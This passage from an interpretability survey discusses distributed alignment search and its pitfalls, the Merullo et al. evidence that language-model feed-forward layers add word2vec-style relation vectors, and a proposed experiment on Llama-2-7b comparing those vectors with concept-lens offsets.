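They also ran DAS on the names task themselves and got similar scores, 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the feed-forward layer. The position of the giver's name scored about 11% just before layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads, and 69% after the layer. No single head in the layer scored above 0%, and the two most important together scored less than 20%, so the signal seems to be spread over many heads.

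### What remains disputed

Both groups agree that one direction in the residual stream carries the position of the giver's name and that the layer-8 feed-forward units carry little of this information. They disagree about what to conclude when a patch in such a layer works.

The layer may contain two signals that normally cancel, and the patch may separate them. Wu and colleagues would count this as a discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly. Their analysis also implies that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components will contain a misleading direction, whatever its weights, and it would be strange if all those layers took part in the task.

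I find Makelov and colleagues more convincing on this point, mainly because of the result with random weights. But in their main experiments, the direction for names switched few answers, though it worked on new sentences, and the directions for facts switched many answers but came from single pairs. A direction that switched most answers, worked on new examples and still lost its effect without its disconnected part would be much stronger evidence that standard checks on DAS are inadequate.

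### Maps that are too flexible

DAS normally allows only rotations and reflections, so each variable has to occupy a linear subspace. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that allowing any reversible map would make the method meaningless, even though some information isn't linear. Under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, there is a reversible map that aligns the two.

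The proof's two main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every possible answer is reachable from some set of activations. An unrestricted map can then work like a lookup table, even if the network doesn't compute the variable. It can identify the input from the activations, store whatever value the algorithm requires in the chosen coordinates, and send each patched combination to activations that produce the required answer.

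Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps, using reversible neural networks. On the four-object task, rotations did noticeably worse in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the information is harder to reach there. The flexible maps did almost perfectly in every layer, but they also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

The results were even more extreme for language models. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on choosing between two names. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose with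 the model's accuracy on the task.

The proof guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. In these tasks, however, the learned maps did generalize to held-out examples. A successful DAS result is therefore evidence in large part because DAS is restricted to linear maps. The concept lens and the projections in earlier sections are also linear, so this result doesn't undermine them, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who tried to improve word arithmetic with a flexible nonlinear map.

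### A vector that turns countries into capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* provides the best evidence that models themselves do something like word arithmetic. They took a vector that the model had added to its own hidden state, rather than one trained for the purpose, and tested whether it had the same effect elsewhere.

Their three main tasks were naming the capitals of 248 countries and territories, capitalizing the first letter of a colour's name, and putting 1,567 verbs into the past tense. The models ranged from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to BLOOM, with 176 billion. To follow a model's progress, they multiplied the hidden state after each layer by the unembedding vectors, as if it were the final hidden state, and looked at the top-ranked token.

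When GPT-2 Medium was given one solved example and asked for the capital of Poland, the top token was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. On average, the same switch from country to capital appeared in most of the models, and it seemed clearer in the larger ones.

The switch happened when the feed-forward layer added its output. If we call that output o, then roughly

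state for Poland + o = state for Warsaw

so o plays the part of Warsaw − Poland in an analogy. To test whether it would work for other countries, Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium a repeating string, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model normally continues with "China", and nothing in the string suggests capitals. They replaced the outputs of the last few feed-forward layers, from about layer 18 on, with o, and the top token became "Beijing".

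| Task | Right word became the top token | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | 37% |
| Lowercase to uppercase | 53.5% | 4% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

The right word often moved up the ranking without reaching first place. On average, it rose from about 10th place to 3rd for the capitals of countries, and from 17th to 4th for the capitals of US states, even though o came from a question about a country. Irregular verbs improved about as much as regular ones, so the past-tense vector does more than add "-ed".

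Merullo and colleagues removed the feed-forward layers in the top third of GPT-2 Medium, which cut its accuracy at capitalizing colours from 41% to 4.5%. Adding the uppercase vector in place of those layers raised accuracy to 29.5%. Subtracting the vector instead pushed the model towards lowercase answers and reduced accuracy to zero.

### How strong is this evidence?

A success rate of 21.3% is modest, but chance can't explain it, because the right capital has to outrank every other token in the vocabulary. The vector may mostly mean "capital city", with the hidden state for China supplying the link to Beijing. That would still be vector arithmetic, since neither part would give the answer alone. In one mistake that fits this explanation, the model answered with another country's capital, giving Vienna for Armenia.

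However, the intervention required replacing several layers, which Merullo and colleagues chose by hand. Changing only one layer moved the right word up the model's ranking but not to the top. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the same procedure worked well for uppercase letters but only weakly for capital cities and past tenses. The researchers suggest that GPT-J may solve these tasks in a less general way, or that they chose the wrong layers.

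This test is less prone to the problem that Makelov and colleagues describe, because the model normally adds this vector to the residual stream and no one optimized it to change the answer. The test doesn't show whether the model adds nearly the same vector when someone asks it about China.

### Limits of the mechanism

Merullo and colleagues found this mechanism only when the model had to recall the answer from training. When the prompt already stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, GPT-2 Medium produced "Warsaw" without first ranking "Poland" highest.

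Capitalizing a colour requires a change that isn't in the prompt, while repeating it in lowercase only requires copying. Removing feed-forward layers, starting from the top of the model, confirmed this difference. With 24 layers gone, BLOOM's accuracy fell by 73 percentage points, to 1%, on capitalizing, but by only 17 points on repeating. Attention heads seem to handle most of the copying, and later feed-forward layers supply what the prompt leaves out.

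Whether a model uses the mechanism also depends on the type of relation. Merullo and colleagues tried six more tasks with GPT-2 Medium. They found no sign of the mechanism for an animal's category, a person's nationality or a country's language, where many inputs can share an answer. The model still answered over 70% of the nationality and language questions correctly, so it must have another method. They conclude that the mechanism applies only to one-to-one relations, such as the one between "able" and "unable". But the results for noun plurals were also mostly negative, so a model doesn't always use the mechanism for one-to-one relations.

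Relations that many words share are also a problem for parallelograms, as we saw with cities and states. This similarity suggests that the two kinds of arithmetic may use the same vectors, but it doesn't show that they do.

### A theory of how models could learn it

In *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) start from evidence that a prompt with solved examples gives a model a vector for the task, which the model combines with the residual stream to recall a fact. They propose a mathematical explanation of this arithmetic, based on analysing training in a framework that arranges concepts in a hierarchy.

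A theory like this could explain why next-token training, which rewards only correct predictions, would produce parallelograms. If the model answers questions about capitals by adding roughly the same vector each time at a late layer, its predictions will be right only if countries and capitals differ by roughly that vector. Training would therefore favour parallel offsets at that point in the model. But a proof about an idealized transformer can show only that such a mechanism is learnable under the proof's assumptions. Experiments would have to test whether Llama-2-7b has learned it.

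### Do these vectors match the concept-lens offsets?

Feucht and colleagues speculate that the later feed-forward layers work with the output of the concept heads. If so, the vectors that Merullo and colleagues found should match the offsets that the concept lens reveals. No experiment has shown this. Feucht and colleagues measured distances between saved states from Llama-2-7b without changing the model's computation, and Merullo and colleagues used other models.

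If the concept heads copy "Poland" to the end of a prompt, they add roughly L × Poland to the state there, where L is the concept lens. To turn this into what they would have added for "Warsaw", a feed-forward layer would have to add L × Warsaw − L × Poland, which is the concept-lens offset.

An experiment on Llama-2-7b could test this as follows:

1. Divide the country-capital pairs into two halves. Using the first half, ask the model for each capital, find the layers where the top token switches from the country to the capital, and average the feed-forward outputs that cause the switch.
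2. Average the concept-lens offsets for the same pairs, and calculate their cosine with the feed-forward vector. For comparison, do the same with offsets for other relations, offsets between raw hidden states, and offsets from a lens built from 80 random heads in the same layers.
3. Using countries from the second half, repeat the test with meaningless strings. Replace the feed-forward outputs with the averaged concept-lens offset, scaled to the length of the feed-forward vector, and count how often the right capital becomes the top token.
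4. Ask ordinary questions about the capitals in the second half, but remove the component along the concept-lens offset from the feed-forward outputs. Check whether accuracy falls more than it does after removing a random direction, and whether the model can still copy a capital that the prompt states.

A high cosine in step 2 wouldn't be enough, because both vectors might just point from countries towards cities. Steps 3 and 4 are more demanding because they test whether the offset can produce the right capital and whether the model depends on it. All the changes are made to the residual stream or to what a layer adds to it, and no direction is chosen for its effect on the answer.

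If the concept-lens offset worked about as well as the model's own vector, that would strongly support the speculation. If only the model's own vector worked, the model would still be adding a relation vector, but not the one the lens reveals. As a further check, the token lens's offsets should match the uppercase vector better than the concept lens's do, because capitalizing a word changes its written form but not its meaning.
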